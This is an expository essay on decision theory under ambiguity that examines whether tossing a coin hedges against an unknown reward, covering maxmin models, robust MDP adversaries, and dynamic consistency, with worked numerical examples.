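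### A theory with the coin first

Monet and Vergopoulos build a full theory in which the coin lands before the agent faces the ambiguity. They start from bets on a fair coin and on the color of a ball drawn from an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportion. The values below are for an agent that gives red and black weights of 0.3 each and counts utility in dollars.

| The bet pays 10 dollars on | Value with the ball first | Value with the coin first |
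|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5 | 5 |
| Red | 3 | 3 |
| Heads and red, or tails and black | 5 | 3 |

The bet in the last row is the one Raiffa's bettor has before tossing the coin. If the ball comes first, the bettor has an even chance of winning whichever colour it is, so the bet is worth 5. If the coin comes first, the bettor then has a bet on red after heads or a bet on black after tails. Each of these is worth 3, so their average is also 3.

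This bet can be described in two ways. In Raiffa's description, the coin determines whether the bettor bets on red or on black. This replaces unknown odds with known ones, so the bettor should welcome the coin. In the other description, the color of the ball determines whether the bettor gets a bet on heads or a bet on tails. Both of those bets have known odds, but which one the bettor gets depends on an event with unknown odds, and an ambiguity-averse bettor might well dislike that. Monet and Vergopoulos find the second reaction just as plausible, and object that the standard framework rules it out before anyone has examined it.

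Their theory keeps Schmeidler's weights for the urn and an ordinary probability for the coin, and reverses only the order in which the agent combines them. An agent is ambiguity averse exactly when it dislikes having ambiguous events determine which of several equally good bets with known odds it gets. If the weights are convex, which is a standard condition, the agent is also more averse to ambiguity than Schmeidler's, because it evaluates the urn separately for each side of the coin rather than only once.

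The difference affects the prices the agent will accept. With the coin first, the agent will pay at most 3 dollars for the bet in the last row and ask at least 7 to sell it to somebody else, since as the seller it fears that the bet will pay. It refuses to trade at any price in between. Schmeidler's agent would buy at any price below 5 and sell at any price above 5.

Monet and Vergopoulos think that whether to put the coin first depends on the application, and that descriptions of a problem often leave the order open. They also admit that their theory has the same kind of fault as the standard one, because it excludes agents that like to randomize between ambiguous bets. They have shown that an agent can reject Raiffa's coin and still have orderly preferences, but not that it should reject the coin.

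### An agent that dislikes the coin

An agent that simply averages worst cases is indifferent between A, B and a coin toss between them. Akita and Nakamura describe an agent that may rank the coin toss below both A and B.

Akita and Nakamura consider an agent that can bet 100 dollars that the temperature in Athens is at least 20 °C, or make the same bet about Beijing, and that knows little about the weather in either city. A bet on Athens depends only on the temperature in Athens. If a coin picks the city, both temperatures matter to the agent before the toss, and after the toss it still has an ambiguous bet. The coin therefore adds a second source of uncertainty without removing the first. They turn this into an axiom under which a coin toss between two options is never better than the better option.

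In their model, the value of a lottery $P$ on acts is

$$U(P)=\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\left[\,\sum_f P(f)\,\min_{\mu\in M}\sum_s\mu(s)\,u(f(s))\;-\;c(M)\right].$$

$M$ is a set of probability distributions that the agent takes seriously, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the collection of sets it can choose from. For any fixed $M$, the sum is the lottery's act-by-act value. A smaller set raises the minimums by leaving out some bad cases, but its cost $c(M)$ is at least as high as a larger set's. Akita and Nakamura suggest that choosing $M$ could represent the agent thinking harder to rule out unreasonable distributions, letting itself be optimistic at some mental cost, or adjusting how cautious it is.

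The agent has to choose one set for the whole lottery. If it bets on Athens, it can put all its effort into narrowing down the weather there, but if a coin will pick the city, it must either split its effort between the two cities or do the full work for both.

Akita and Nakamura support this model with a puzzle by the economist Mark Machina. A box holds 50 balls that are red or blue and 50 that are green or purple, but the number of each color is unknown.

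| Bet | Red | Blue | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Second | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |

If any split is possible, each bet has a worst-case expected payoff of 50, so the maxmin rule ranks them equally. But an ambiguity-averse person may prefer the second bet because it depends on only one of the unknown splits. An experiment by L'Haridon and Placido (2010) confirmed this pattern. The costly-perception model can explain the preference, because an agent with the second bet needs to think only about green and purple. However, the puzzle doesn't involve a coin, and Akita and Nakamura leave the question of when people dislike a coin to future experiments.

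One of their numerical examples uses two acts with the same payoffs as A and B. Let $\mu$ be the probability of $r_1$, and suppose that the agent can take seriously any interval of probabilities with a width of one half, at no cost. For A it picks the interval from 0.5 to 1, which makes A worth 0.5. For B it picks the interval from 0 to 0.5, which makes B worth 0.5 as well. For the coin it has to settle on one interval, from $x$ to $x+0.5$, and gets

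$$\tfrac12\,x+\tfrac12\,\bigl(1-(x+0.5)\bigr)=0.25$$

whatever $x$ it picks. This agent ranks A and B above C, with its 0.4, and C above the coin. As long as it chooses only among single acts, nobody could tell it apart from a Bayesian with even odds.

The optimism reading fits this ranking better than the story about Athens and Beijing. On the optimism reading, the agent expects $r_1$ when it has A and $r_2$ when it has B, but it cannot expect both at once. The Athens and Beijing story does not explain the ranking, because A and B both depend on which of two rewards is true, so a coin toss between them adds no new ambiguous event. Akita and Nakamura make the same point about experiments with a two-colour urn.

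The weather bets are a weak argument against hedging for another reason. It could be cold in both cities, and then both bets would lose. Flipping a coin to choose between them would therefore not raise the worst case, even for an agent that averages state by state, just as it would not help a hospital planner whose patients may hate the side effects of both drugs. The example gives a reason to dislike some coins, but it is irrelevant to whether the coin between A and B is a hedge.

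### Choosing C when the coin is better under every reward

An agent that averages worst cases prefers C to the coin, although the coin has the higher expected value under both $r_1$ and $r_2$. The loss can be larger than 0.1. If C were worth 0.01 under both rewards, the agent would still choose it over a coin worth 0.5 under both. The possible loss is smaller for an agent that is less uncertain. If it thinks the probability of $r_1$ is between 0.3 and 0.7, it values A, B and the coin at 0.3 each, and gives up the coin only for an action worth more than 0.3.

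Defenders of the view reply that this objection assumes the reward is resolved before the coin, which is the point in dispute. Monet and Vergopoulos argue that comparing options reward by reward makes sense if the reward is resolved first, because the agent can then ask how well off it would be under each reward before the coin lands. If the coin lands first, the agent would naturally ask how well off it would be after heads and after tails, and C does better in both cases, by 0.4 to 0.

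This reply does not change the coin's expected value. If the coin is fair and independent of the reward, the agent takes the right action half the time under both $r_1$ and $r_2$, whether the coin is tossed before or after the reward is fixed. Defenders of the view have to accept that the coin has an expected value of 0.5 under every candidate reward, and deny that this is a reason to toss it.

Their critics have to deny a principle that looks just as reasonable, which is that an agent that prefers C to both A and B should also prefer C to a coin toss between them. It also seems that the agent should prefer the coin to C if the coin is better under every reward. In the example, it cannot do both. A Bayesian avoids the conflict because it always ranks A or B above C. Monet and Vergopoulos report the general result that an agent that follows both principles cannot be sensitive to ambiguity.

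An ambiguity-averse agent therefore has to give up one of the two comparisons. If it tosses the coin, then once the coin has landed it will have to take an action it ranks below C. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2016), in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, prove that an agent whose later choices always agree with its earlier plans is indifferent to tossing a coin before the state is resolved.

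## Is the true reward settled before the coin is flipped?

Both sides of the dispute over whether a coin toss hedges appeal to timing. Raiffa's bettor tosses a coin to bet on a ball that somebody has already drawn and hidden, while Saito's football fan tosses one before the World Cup final has begun. If the order of events decides whether the coin hedges, an agent with an unknown reward needs to know whether that reward is settled before the toss, like the ball, or after it, like the match.

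### What is settled and what the agent knows

The order in which the coin and the reward are settled can differ from the order in which the agent learns them, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose two fans on a flight want to bet on a final that ended an hour ago. The match already has a winner, but neither fan knows who it is. One of them tosses a coin to choose a team and hears the result at the airport. A fan who tosses a coin to bet before kick-off also sees the coin first and the result second, but then the coin lands before either team has won.

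When a coin could be useful, the agent nearly always sees how it landed before learning the true reward. An agent that already knew the reward would not need a coin, and an agent cannot follow a coin without seeing the result. Once it has seen the coin, it is about to take either A or B, each with a worst case of 0. If that were enough to make the coin worthless, no coin would work as a hedge, whether the reward was settled before or after the flip.

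Theories of ambiguity tend to use the word "resolution" both for the order in which things are settled and for the order in which the agent learns them. Monet and Vergopoulos give three reasons why an agent might treat the coin as resolving first: it may know that this is the true order, it may believe so, or it may find this order useful because it allows for more aversion to ambiguity. Only the first reason depends on the actual order. An agent with the third reason chooses the order to suit its attitude to ambiguity, which the order was supposed to explain. Their agent also considers how well off it would be after observing each side of the coin, which concerns what it learns.

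The operations researchers Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, use "ex ante" and "ex post" in yet another sense. For them, randomization is ex ante if the agent sees the coin before deciding what to do, and ex post if it commits to a plan and sees the coin later. They report a general consensus that a coin seen before the decision should not help. In their main example, a manager commits to a plan, rolls dice, starts the project the dice pick, and only then learns what the project is worth. The dice still reduce the manager's risk, even though the manager sees them before learning the project's value.

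If the coin and the reward are independent, the odds are the same whether the reward is settled before or after the toss. But the fan on the plane can be surer of that independence than the fan before kick-off, because no bet can change the result of a match that is over. A bet could affect a match still to come, for instance if the fan is one of the players. Similarly, the reward could depend on the toss only if it is fixed afterwards.

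### Saito's degree of belief

Saito lets the agent be partly convinced that the coin works. Let $J(f)$ be the maxmin value of an act $f$, and let $\rho(f)$ be the probability with which the agent's randomization picks $f$. The randomization is then worth

$$\delta\,J\!\left(\sum_f \rho(f)\,f\right)+(1-\delta)\sum_f \rho(f)\,J(f),$$

where $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the agent believes that randomizing removes the effects of ambiguity. The first term uses the state-by-state value described earlier, and the second uses the act-by-act value.

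For the fair coin between A and B, the first term contributes $0.5\,\delta$ and the second contributes nothing. Action C is worth 0.4 whatever $\delta$ is. The coin is therefore better only if $0.5\,\delta>0.4$, which means that $\delta$ must exceed 0.8. Combining the two does not help. An agent that takes C with probability $c$ and otherwise tosses the coin gets

$$0.5\,\delta\,(1-c)+0.4\,c,$$

which is highest at $c=0$ or at $c=1$. As its belief grows, the agent keeps choosing C until $\delta$ reaches 0.8 and then switches completely to the coin.

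The threshold depends on the alternatives and on how much the agent knows. If C were worth only 0.01, the agent would toss the coin as soon as $\delta$ exceeded 0.02. If C is worth 0.4 but the agent knows that the probability of $r_1$ is between 0.3 and 0.7, A and B are worth 0.3 each and the coin is worth $0.3+0.2\,\delta$, so the threshold falls to 0.5. In general, if the probability of $r_1$ could be anywhere in an interval of width $w$ centred on one half, the coin is worth

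$$\tfrac12-\tfrac{(1-\delta)\,w}{2}.$$

The amount subtracted is the premium Saito's agent would pay to bet on the urn with known odds rather than on a colour of its choice from the other urn.

This premium combines $w$ and $\delta$, which an observer may want to separate. An agent with $w=0.4$ and no faith in coins ($\delta=0$) has a premium of 0.2, while an agent that knows nothing about the odds ($w=1$) but has $\delta=0.8$ has a premium of only 0.1, so the better-informed agent looks more averse to ambiguity. An experimenter can separate the two quantities by also measuring the premium with the colour fixed in advance. The agent then has nothing to randomize over, and its premium is $w/2$. Dividing the premium for a free choice by the premium for a fixed colour gives $1-\delta$.

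Saito infers $\delta$ from choices between menus, where the agent first picks a set of acts and later picks an act from that set. This doesn't require observing a coin toss, which is useful because people may randomize in their heads. An agent with $\delta=0$ gains nothing from having B in addition to A. With $\delta=1$, having both is worth 0.5 more than having A alone, as much as if the agent could also choose any state-by-state mixture of them. If having both is worth 0.3 more, $\delta$ is 0.6, and that agent would choose C over the coin. Saito shows that each extreme requires a strong axiom and suggests that most people fall in between. For an agent with a single probability distribution, the two terms in the formula are equal, so $\delta$ makes no difference.

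It is less clear what $\delta$ is a belief about. Saito describes it as the probability that randomizing eliminates the effects of uncertainty, but also remarks that doubting that the coin helps makes more sense if the ball is drawn after the toss. This suggests reading $\delta$ as the probability that the reward is already settled. An agent that is 90% sure of this would toss the coin, and one that is 70% sure would take C. On this reading, the agent could at least look for evidence about when the reward is settled. But the reading also implies that the coin is worthless whenever the reward is settled after the toss, even if the reward and the coin are independent.

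### When nature settles part of the question first

The model of Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, builds the order of events into the uncertainty itself. The agent believes that nature has picked a scenario before the agent moves, and will pick a probability distribution from that scenario afterwards. A scenario is a set of distributions, and the agent does not know which scenario nature has picked. Akita and Nakamura call the resulting rule "double MEU", short for double maxmin expected utility, because it takes a minimum twice:

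$$U(P)=\min_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\ \sum_f P(f)\,\min_{\mu\in M}\ \sum_s \mu(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the collection of possible scenarios and $P(f)$ is the probability that the agent's coin picks $f$. The outer minimum is over the scenario, which is the same however the coin lands. The inner minimum is over the distribution, and the agent takes it separately for each act.

Suppose first that nature settles everything before the agent moves. Each scenario then contains a single distribution, which gives $r_1$ some probability $p$, and the inner minimum has nothing to choose from. The coin is worth

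$$\min_{p}\left[\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,(1-p)\right]=0.5.$$

Now suppose that nature settles everything after the coin is flipped. There is only one scenario, and it contains every distribution, so the agent takes the worst case of A and the worst case of B separately. The coin is worth $\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12\cdot0=0$.

Between these extremes, nature may narrow the probability of $r_1$ to an interval of width $w$ before the agent moves. If the interval runs from $x$ to $x+w$, A is worth $x$ and B is worth $1-x-w$. The coin flip is worth their average, $(1-w)/2$, whatever $x$ is.

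| What nature settles before the agent moves | A alone, or B alone | Fair coin | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact probability of $r_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| An interval of width 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| An interval of width 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| An interval of width 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The coin beats C only if the interval is narrower than 0.2. In this example, Ke and Zhang's agent values the coin exactly as Saito's does with $\delta=1-w$, so the threshold of 0.8 is now a condition on how much is settled before the coin is flipped.

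The row for a width of 0.5 also shows how close this model is to the one in which an agent dislikes coins. Akita and Nakamura's agent has the same intervals to choose from and also values the coin at 0.25, but it picks the interval that best suits its action, so it values A and B at 0.5 each and avoids the coin. Ke and Zhang's agent assumes the worst interval, so it values A and B at 0 each and prefers the coin.

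The two models of partial belief can value coin flips differently when the agent is unsure about more than one thing. A patient may already have a firm view about pain that the hospital planner doesn't know, but no view yet about how much being able to travel next year will matter. Suppose that two pairs of treatments each have the payoffs of A and B, which depend on the patient's view of pain for the first pair and on the view of travel for the second. For Ke and Zhang's agent, a coin flip between the first pair is worth 0.5 and a coin flip between the second pair is worth 0. Saito's agent has a single $\delta$ and must value both coin flips at $0.5\,\delta$. Ke and Zhang's model therefore suits a planner better, because the planner can consider separately whether each unknown is already settled.

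### Adversaries that see the action

Researchers in robust optimization reach the same two valuations by imagining a game. The agent chooses a policy, and an adversary, usually called nature, chooses the unknown quantities to hurt the agent as much as possible. The adversary knows the policy's probabilities, and the valuation depends on whether it also sees the action the agent draws before choosing.

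If the adversary has to commit before seeing the action, a single reward applies to every action the agent might draw, and the agent can get

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r}\ \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a).$$

An adversary that responds to the action can choose a different reward for each one, which leaves the agent with

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_a \pi(a)\,\min_{r} r(a)=\max_a\ \min_r r(a).$$

Against this second adversary, the agent's best option is the single action with the highest worst-case value. In the example, the agent can get 0.5 against the first adversary by flipping the coin, and 0.4 against the second by taking C.

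The distinction is easy to miss in work on Markov decision processes. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) studied agents unsure of the transition probabilities, and *Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (2018) credits them with an example in which every optimal policy is randomized. In these problems, the unknown probabilities may be linked across the actions in one state but not across states. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet*, point out that this kind of result assumes nature does not observe the agent's last action, and that authors often leave this assumption unstated.

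Suppose that one action succeeds with an unknown probability $x$ between 0.1 and 0.9, and the other succeeds with probability $1-x$. If $x$ is fixed before the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the agent succeeds half the time, whatever $x$ is. If $x$ can depend on the action chosen, then in the worst case it is 0.1 after the first action and 0.9 after the second, and the agent succeeds one time in ten.

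Grand-Clément relates the two adversaries to two kinds of game. If each action's unknowns vary independently, the problem corresponds to a game with perfect information, like chess, where players see every earlier move. If the unknowns are linked within a state, it corresponds to a game where both players move at once, like rock-paper-scissors. Randomizing helps in rock-paper-scissors because the opponent cannot see the move before choosing their own.

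Whether an adversary should see the action depends on what the adversary represents. In an example from *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a firm orders stock without knowing what demand will be. An adversary that sees the order can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one. The paper argues that such an adversary has too much freedom, since it is natural to assume that demand does not depend on the order.

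Whether the adversary acts before or after the random draw can make a large difference. Delage and colleagues describe a manager who must pick one of five projects, each with a low and a high possible payoff. The adversary can shift probability towards the low payoffs, but has a limited budget for all the projects together. The best single project guarantees an expected value of $0.50 million. Choosing at random among three of the projects, with probabilities of 47%, 30% and 23%, raises the guaranteed expected value to $1.48 million. Randomizing helps only because the adversary must allocate its budget before it knows which project the manager will draw. If it could wait, it would use the whole budget to force the drawn project's low payoff, and the same random choice would have an expected value of about −$0.17 million.

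Adding more candidate rewards can widen the gap. Delage and colleagues use an urn with balls of many colours, where the bettor names a colour and loses only if the ball drawn has that colour. The equivalent for rewards has ten actions and ten candidate rewards, each of which makes a different action worth 0 and the other nine worth 1. Each action has a worst case of 0, while picking one of the ten uniformly at random has an expected value of 0.9 under every candidate. If an adversary chooses the reward after seeing the action, the random choice is again worth 0.

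### When the agent can blend its actions

In *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control* (Shapiro and Li, 2024), nature and the agent choose at the same time at every stage. The paper proves that, under mild technical conditions, the agent has an optimal policy without randomization exactly when the game restricted to single actions has a saddle point at every stage. A saddle point is a pair of choices, one for each side, that neither side would change if it knew the other's. The example with A, B and C has no saddle point. If the agent takes C, all weightings of the two rewards are equally good for nature, but under every weighting A or B is better than C for the agent.

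Shapiro and Li also show that randomizing doesn't help if the problem is convex, which roughly means that the agent can choose any action between two others and do at least as well as the average of the two. For example, a firm unsure whether to order 100 or 200 units of stock can order 150, and its cost will be no higher than the average cost of the two orders, whatever demand turns out to be.

A blend of this kind also avoids the dispute about timing. Suppose the hospital could combine half doses of the harsh and gentle treatments, and the combination was worth 0.5 under both rewards. It would be a single act with a worst case of 0.5, so agents that value lotteries act by act would accept it as readily as agents that value them state by state. Only when the agent must choose one option or the other, as with surgery and no surgery, does the coin matter and the agent need a view about when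 the reward is settled.

### Rewards that are fixed and rewards that are still forming

Shapiro and Li's basic assumption is that the probabilities of the uncertain events do not depend on what the agent does. They call this reasonable in many applications, such as a firm facing uncertain demand. When the true reward is unknown, the matching assumption is that it does not depend on which action the agent draws.

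Randomizing is safest when the true reward is already fixed. If a patient has long had a settled view of how much pain is worth enduring for an extra year of life, the planner's coin flip cannot change it. Even if the planner never learns that view, the coin flip has an expected reward of 0.5 whichever view the patient holds.

Values that people have yet to form are a weaker case for the hedge because the planner's choice may influence them. Their forming later is not itself a problem. A patient's priorities next year may depend on a grandchild who has not been born yet, but if the treatment doesn't influence those priorities, the planner still has an even chance of having chosen the treatment that suits them. The planner can rarely be sure of this, because the patient will form these priorities while living with the results of the treatment.

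Suppose the treatment does have an influence. There are then four ways things could turn out, if we count each treatment as either a success or a failure in the patient's eyes:

| How the patient's values turn out | A | B | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| They favour A, whatever the treatment | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| They favour B, whatever the treatment | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| They come to favour the treatment received | 1 | 1 | 1 |
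| They turn against the treatment received | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flipping a coin still works as a hedge if the patient adapts to whichever treatment they get. The hedge fails only if the planner cannot rule out a patient who would come to regret whichever treatment they get. That possibility has the same effect as letting each action's reward vary independently.

The planner may know that this kind of regret is unlikely. If its probability is at most $\varepsilon$, and the patient's values are otherwise unaffected, the coin is worth at least $0.5\,(1-\varepsilon)$, so when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.2 it beats a compromise that is certain to be worth 0.4. However, a patient who would turn against A or B might also turn against the compromise. In that case C is worth only $0.4\,(1-\varepsilon)$, and the coin stays ahead unless regret is certain. A changeable reward therefore counts against the coin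 only to the extent that the compromise is less exposed to the change.

Randomizing can still hedge when the true reward depends on the policy's probabilities or on earlier actions. Patients may react to the hospital's published policy of treating 50% of them with each drug, but react the same way whichever drug they get. The maxmin rule already assumes the least favourable reward for the policy's probabilities, so this reaction cannot push the coin's expected reward below 0.5 as long as $r_1$ and $r_2$ remain the only candidates. Delage and colleagues mention a similar point about security, where a defender can gain by randomizing if the attacker knows the probabilities but cannot see the actual choice. Shapiro and Li note that the adversary's options may also depend on the agent's past actions without essentially changing their analysis. For example, last month's treatment may have changed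 what the patient could want this month, but a coin tossed this month can still hedge among the remaining possibilities.

### Does the worst case need an adversary?

The worst-case rule can be justified even though no opponent is choosing the reward to harm the agent. Delage and colleagues derive it from two assumptions about an agent that dislikes ambiguity. One is that option A is at least as good as option B if every lottery A might turn out to be is also one B might turn out to be, because A is then less ambiguous. The other is that A is at least as good as B if it is at least as good under every probability distribution the agent considers possible.

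When the agent has no probabilities, A could be any lottery between 1 and 0, including a certain 0. A certain 0 is less ambiguous than A, so it is at least as good. A is also at least as good as a certain 0, because it cannot yield less under any distribution. The agent must therefore value A at exactly 0. The fair coin between A and B gives an even chance of 1 and 0 under every distribution, so it is unambiguous and the agent values it at 0.5.

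The derivation shows that pessimism does not require an opponent, but it does not prove that flipping a coin hedges against an unknown reward. It describes each option only by the overall odds it might give, so it leaves out whether the coin is tossed before or after the reward is settled. Delage and colleagues acknowledge that their agent must consider betting on a colour picked by a fair coin exactly equivalent to betting on an urn with known equal proportions. Someone who thinks the order matters will reject that equivalence, as do the economists who drop the "reversal of order" assumption.

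Without an adversary, however, those economists' view is harder to defend when the reward is already fixed. The coin is worth 0 only if $r_2$ is true when it lands heads and $r_1$ is true when it lands tails. An opponent who watched the coin could arrange this, and so could a patient who turns against whatever treatment they get. But a reward fixed in advance can't depend on how the coin lands, and the coin's expected value isn't 0 under either $r_1$ or $r_2$, so an agent that values the coin at 0 is guarding against something it knows cannot happen.

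The agent could reply that it is only judging its position after the coin has landed and makes no claim about how the coin and the reward are connected. Even if the reward was fixed years ago, the agent still does not know what it is, so C is then the better choice by the agent's own rule.

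## Will the agent do what the coin says?

Even when the reward is fixed in advance, tossing a coin is worth 0.5 only to an agent that then takes the action the coin picks. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, and the coin picks A. If the agent now applies the maxmin rule again, A is worth 0, because $r_2$ may be true. C is worth 0.4 and another toss is worth 0.5, so the agent tosses again. The comparison is the same after every toss, so the agent never acts and never gets the 0.5.

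The hedge still fails if the number of tosses is limited. An agent that may toss only once takes C as soon as the coin has landed. If it may toss ten times, each toss takes one step, and $\gamma=0.9$, the agent values another toss at 0.45, which is more than C, so it uses all ten and then takes C. Discounted to the start, C is then worth about 0.14 instead of 0.4.

The same problem arises when the odds are known, for people whose preferences depart from expected utility. *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* (Dekel, Safra and Segal, 1991) describes someone who is indifferent between two lotteries but would rather let a coin decide between them. Once the coin has landed, this person seems to have a reason to toss it again. The problem is worse if one lottery is better than the other, because the person would never carry out the inferior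 one. For example, let A yield 0.1 instead of 0 under $r_2$, and suppose that C is unavailable and the agent can toss only once. The toss has an expected value of at least 0.5 under both rewards. But after tails the agent swaps B for A, because B's worst case is 0 and A's is 0.1. It therefore ends up with A however the coin lands, and is guaranteed only 0.1.

### Why a consistent agent may see no value in the coin

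*Ambiguity, randomization and the timing of resolution of uncertainty* sets out the three assumptions that Eichberger and colleagues use to prove that a consistent agent is indifferent to a coin tossed before the state is resolved. *Dynamic consistency* means that if two plans differ only in what the agent does after heads, the agent ranks them the same way before the toss as it will after heads. *Consequentialism* means that after heads the agent ignores what it would have done after tails. The third assumption is that the coin is independent of the reward, so learning how it landed does not change how the agent ranks A, B and C.

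Together, these assumptions imply that following the coin is worth no more to the agent than taking B whatever happens. The two plans differ only after heads, when the first leads to A and the second to B. After heads, the agent ignores the tails branch and is still indifferent between A and B, as it was before the toss. By dynamic consistency, it must also be indifferent between the two plans before the toss.

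By the same reasoning, the agent also prefers C to the coin. Replacing A with C after heads improves the plan, and replacing B with C after tails improves it again, so the agent now takes C for certain. This argument doesn't depend on the maxmin rule, so it applies to any agent that meets the three assumptions and prefers C to both A and B.

The argument does not apply when the agent learns the coin's result after the state. Suppose a machine tosses the coin out of sight and carries out the action it picks. The agent later learns which reward is true, and then which action the machine took. Once it knows the reward, it faces the even lottery of the ex post tree, which is worth 0.5 whichever reward is true. The agent never knows that the coin picked A while still uncertain about the reward, so it is never in a position to rank A below C. This is why Eichberger and colleagues find that a dynamically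 consistent agent can strictly prefer some ex post randomizations.

### Bade's two kinds of agent

*Dynamic Semi-Consistency* (Bade, 2022) starts with an agent that values the coin at 0.5 before the toss. To carry out its plan, this agent must prefer A to C after heads, although it preferred C to A before the toss. Learning how the coin landed must therefore reverse its ranking, even though the coin has nothing to do with the reward. Bade proves that an ambiguity-averse agent can follow through on all its best plans without such reversals only if it is Bayesian, and therefore not really averse to ambiguity.

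An agent that accepts the reversals can be averse to ambiguity, but an observer couldn't tell this from its choices. Bade shows that for any choices the agent makes, some Bayesian facing the same problem could make the same ones. This extends Kuzmics's result to agents that receive signals before they act.

Eichberger and colleagues' agent ignores the coin and Bade's obeys it, though both are dynamically consistent. They differ in what they hold fixed. Eichberger and colleagues require the ranking after the toss to match the ranking of A, B and C before it, and the value of the coin has to fall. Bade's consistent agent keeps the value of the coin, and its later ranking has to change. Bade also describes a *semi-consistent* agent, which keeps both and does not follow through:

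| Agent | Is the coin better than C before the toss? | After heads, is C better than A? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eichberger and colleagues' agent | No | Yes | Takes C |
| Bade's consistent agent | Yes | No | Tosses the coin and obeys it |
| Bade's semi-consistent agent | Yes | Yes | Takes C, because it knows it would not obey the coin |

A semi-consistent agent sticks to its plans when it learns something about the world, but learning how an independent coin landed never changes its preferences. It therefore carries out its best pure plans, which involve no coin, but only some of its best mixed ones. Bade proves that it can choose only among lotteries over pure plans that are already best on their own. In the example, C is the only such plan. The linear program described earlier lets the agent pick any point in the polytope, which assumes that the agent will follow every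 random draw. Bade (2016) writes in an early draft of *Dynamic Semi-Consistency* that the usual framework imposes the ability to follow these draws "by fiat".

Bade's result implies that an extra option can stop a semi-consistent agent from hedging and leave it worse off. If A and B are the only actions and the agent cannot toss twice, it can still use the coin. A and B are each worth 0, so it has no reason to depart from whichever one the coin picks, and the toss is worth 0.5. If C then becomes available, the agent takes C, even if C is worth only 0.01. In that case, by the agent's own judgement before the toss, adding C has reduced the value it can expect from 0.5 to 0.01.

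Bade argues that an agent should stick to its plans after a signal, though not after a coin toss, because an agent that always evaluates its options afresh can be worse off for having learned something. Suppose that an event has a probability of 60%. The agent can bet on it, bet against it, or take an even chance of a slightly smaller prize. It does best to bet on the event. But before betting, it gets a signal that depends on a ball drawn from an urn of black and yellow balls in unknown proportion. One signal means that either the event happened and the ball was yellow, or it did not happen and the ball was black. If every ball is yellow, this signal proves that the event happened, and if every ball is black, it proves the opposite. Both bets now have a worst case of 0, so the agent takes the even chance. It does the same after the other signal. Its chance of winning has dropped from 60%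 to 50%, which it could have avoided by ignoring the signal and keeping to its original bet, as a semi-consistent agent does.

An agent that ignores coins may lose much less than this. In another of Bade's examples, the agent chooses between two risky actions, one of which yields 21 and the other 0, and a safe action that yields 10. A signal reveals the right risky action 70% of the time. Otherwise, the agent knows only that each risky action has a chance of between 1/3 and 2/3 of being right, so a risky action's expected payoff could be as low as 7, and the agent plays safe. Its expected payoff is 17.7. If it instead tossed a coin to choose a risky action in the unclear cases, and followed the result, its expected payoff would be 17.85.

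Bade wants a theory in which ambiguity aversion visibly affects behaviour, and semi-consistency provides one. That is a good reason for an economist to model people as semi-consistent, but it doesn't give an agent that wants the hedge a reason to be so, since the agent ranks the coin above C before the toss.

### Ways to keep the hedge

The simplest remedy is for the agent to bind itself so that it cannot take C after the coin toss. In the example, the agent would give up as much as 0.1 to be bound before the toss, but once the coin has picked A, it would give up as much as 0.4 to be released. If someone sold it the binding for 0.05 and then the release for 0.3, it would end up with C and only 0.05 of its value left. Binding therefore works only if nobody can sell the agent a way out. It also prevents the agent from responding to relevant new information. A hospital that had bound itself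 to the treatment it drew could not switch if the patient turned out to be allergic, unless it had included an exception beforehand.

An agent may also be able to keep to its plan without a lock. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, distinguish three kinds of agent. A *myopic* agent does whatever looks best at each moment, so it tosses the coin and then takes C. A *sophisticated* agent foresees this and takes C without tossing. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) analyses this kind of foresight, which economists call consistent planning. A *resolute* agent tosses the coin and takes A because that was the plan. This idea is associated with the philosopher Edward McClennen. Ellsberg was resolute when he refused to pay to exchange an envelope that a coin had picked for him.

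Resolute choice gets the agent 0.5 instead of the sophisticated agent's 0.4, and nobody has to enforce it, but it violates consequentialism. A resolute agent takes A after tossing a coin, yet would take C if it had the same options and information and had never tossed one. Bradley and Stefánsson report that most decision theorists think rationality requires sophistication. Ambiguity-averse people in an experiment by Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) were also more likely to satisfy consequentialism than dynamic consistency.

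Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends agents that give up consequentialism. On this view, a risk that the agent has already borne still counts after it has passed. The agent should therefore judge its options after heads together with what it would have done after tails. In the example, that means valuing an action $x$ after heads at

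$$\min_i\left[\tfrac12\,r_i(x)+\tfrac12\,r_i(\mathrm{B})\right].$$

| Option after heads | Value if the agent starts afresh | Value if it counts the tails branch |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Take B | 0 | 0 |
| Take C | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Toss again between A and B | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The agent now wants to take A, so it no longer tosses the coin endlessly. Tossing again after heads would give B a three-quarters chance and A one quarter, which is a worse hedge than the original toss.

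This defence requires the agent to remember its plan, including the parts it can no longer carry out. Dekel and colleagues also show that it conflicts with backward induction, the standard method of solving a sequence of decisions. Backward induction starts from the last decision and treats whatever remains at each point as a separate problem. An agent that counts past risks cannot separate the remaining decisions from the earlier ones.

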